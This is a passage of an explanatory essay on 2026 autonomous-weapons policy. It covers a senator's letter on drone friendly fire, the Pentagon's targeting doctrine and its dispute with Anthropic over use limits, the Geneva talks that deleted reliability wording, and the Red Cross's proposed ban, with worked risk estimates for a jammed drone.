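A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether those countries had been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to address civilian harm.

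In his most original question, Gallego asked for any assessment the Pentagon had of the threat that an enemy might steer an American drone into a village. American forces depend on foreign bases and on permission to fly over foreign countries, and a host government might withdraw that permission if an American drone killed people in its country. An enemy could therefore gain more from such a strike than from making the drone miss. Most deception in war has aimed only to protect the deceiver's own forces, and testers who look only for that kind would overlook attempts to make a weapon hit a particular wrong target. Gallego offered no evidence that anyone had tried this.

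The Pentagon had already approved a revised targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, a new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

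The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is about the present, so it is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future. Neither sets a binding limit. Jamming removes human monitoring, so a weapon whose safety depends on monitoring needs a separate rule for when nobody can watch it.

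### Who may restrict or disable the software

In early 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that supplied software for its classified networks. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using the company's chatbot, Claude. Hegseth also moved to class Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a status that exists to guard against foreign sabotage, and the company sued.

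According to NDTV, Anthropic's reasons for its position on weapons were that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Good tests showing that the software had become reliable enough would remove only the first reason.

The government's case is about authority and supply. Hegseth's demand implies that lawfulness is the only limit a supplier may insist on. The June memorandum, which names no company, bases trust in the military on an unbroken chain of command. It also criticises earlier administrations for depending on single suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act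 against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

The government has good security reasons not to let suppliers disable its weapons. An enemy could steal access to any channel that a supplier can use to switch off a weapon, and fear of this kept destruct devices off American nuclear missiles. Such a channel would not have saved the villagers either, because a jammed drone can't receive commands from its manufacturer or its operator.

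The ban on unapproved changes could delay urgent fixes. If a supplier discovers that its software mistakes a common bus for a troop carrier, it has to wait for approval before correcting the drones already in service. In 1991, the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after a missile hit the barracks, so the speed of approval could matter a great deal.

Anthropic's proposed guarantee would have limited what the military could do with the software, but would not have given the company any means of stopping a drone in flight. Manufacturers routinely say what their products are not fit for, but deciding who has the final say is difficult. If the company has it, a private firm can rule out a use of force that elected leaders consider necessary and lawful, while leaving the decision to the Pentagon means that the people who want the capability also judge whether it is ready. An independent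 testing office would be a better judge than either, but the Pentagon has been shrinking its own testing office.

Lawfulness alone is also a weaker requirement than it seems. Existing law already obliges armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. But calling off the attack on the truck was not feasible once the link had gone. Nobody could have acted differently in the last ten minutes, so a legal review would have to look for any fault in the army's earlier decisions to choose the lost-link rule and to send the drone into an area where it could expect jamming.

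### The words removed in Geneva

The December 2025 draft of an international text by the UN's expert group would have allowed a self-destruct timer instead of a way to deactivate the weapon from outside. A timer set for 30 minutes would not have stopped a drone that reached the truck after 20.

The final session, in early September 2026, removed other requirements. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, relays a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the talks. According to the report, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, met in closed session for about 15 hours. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that a person must check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. One of the Post's sources called the process "death by a thousand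 small cuts". Human Rights Watch, in its account of the final report, also says that the words "predictable" and "reliable" were removed.

Fakti's account includes no explanation from either government. Russia has long argued in these talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, which would be a reason to resist any new requirement. The American motive is harder to infer, because the Pentagon's own directive already requires weapons to work as anticipated and makes reliability one of its principles for AI. The US may object more to being bound by this standard than to the standard itself. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive in 90 days, whereas a treaty could let other states treat every malfunction as a violation.

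The wording of these requirements is also open to dispute. "Reliable" is hard to enforce without a number, and "predictable" can refer to a weapon's behaviour or to its effects. Everyone involved in the drone strike could predict that the drone would fly on to the truck, but nobody at launch knew who would be in the truck 20 minutes later. A requirement for predictable behaviour would have permitted the strike, while a requirement for predictable effects might have ruled it out.

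Even so, diplomats could have defined the words instead of deleting them. The deleted human check would have made no difference in this case, because the operator had looked at the truck before launch. It would have mattered for weapons that find their own targets, and for those weapons it is probably the most important of the three deletions. According to the Post, the critics fear more harm to civilians and a faster move to "riskier, automated warfare".

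### Two more years of talks

At their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The convention's members decide by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the objectors.

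Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result a "significant achievement". According to Anews, Nakamitsu acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said one was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, however, criticized a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances.

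A deadline for a text is progress after more than ten years of discussion, but the states that would not accept the word "negotiate" now can also block a binding protocol in two years. The conference changed nothing for an army deciding this winter what a jammed drone should do.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity. It pointed to an October 2026 resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Red Cross wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others.

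The second prohibition would not cover the drone, because it was aimed at a truck, even though it kills the people inside. If the drone does not count as autonomous, because an operator picked the truck, the first would not cover it either. If the operator had instead sent it to find any army truck near the village, the drone would be autonomous, and the first prohibition would cover it if it was unpredictable. The Red Cross is concerned about how hard it is to predict and limit the effects of these weapons. On that reading, whether the drone is unpredictable depends on how much can change before it strikes.

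In the earlier example, a change that would make an attack wrong happens once every ten hours on average. If states prohibited any use with more than a 5 percent risk of such a change, a weapon could fly for about 31 minutes without contact or fresh information. Near a busy road, where such changes might happen once an hour, the limit would be about three minutes. A 20-minute flight there would carry a risk of 28 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the earlier example.

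The same drone would thus be legal over an empty plain and illegal beside the village. That makes sense for protecting civilians, but the prohibition would apply to particular uses, so inspectors could not enforce it by examining the weapon. Commanders would also have to estimate how quickly things change in places they may know only from a scout's video. They could easily underestimate this, and the jamming that prevents a recall also prevents the army from discovering the mistake.
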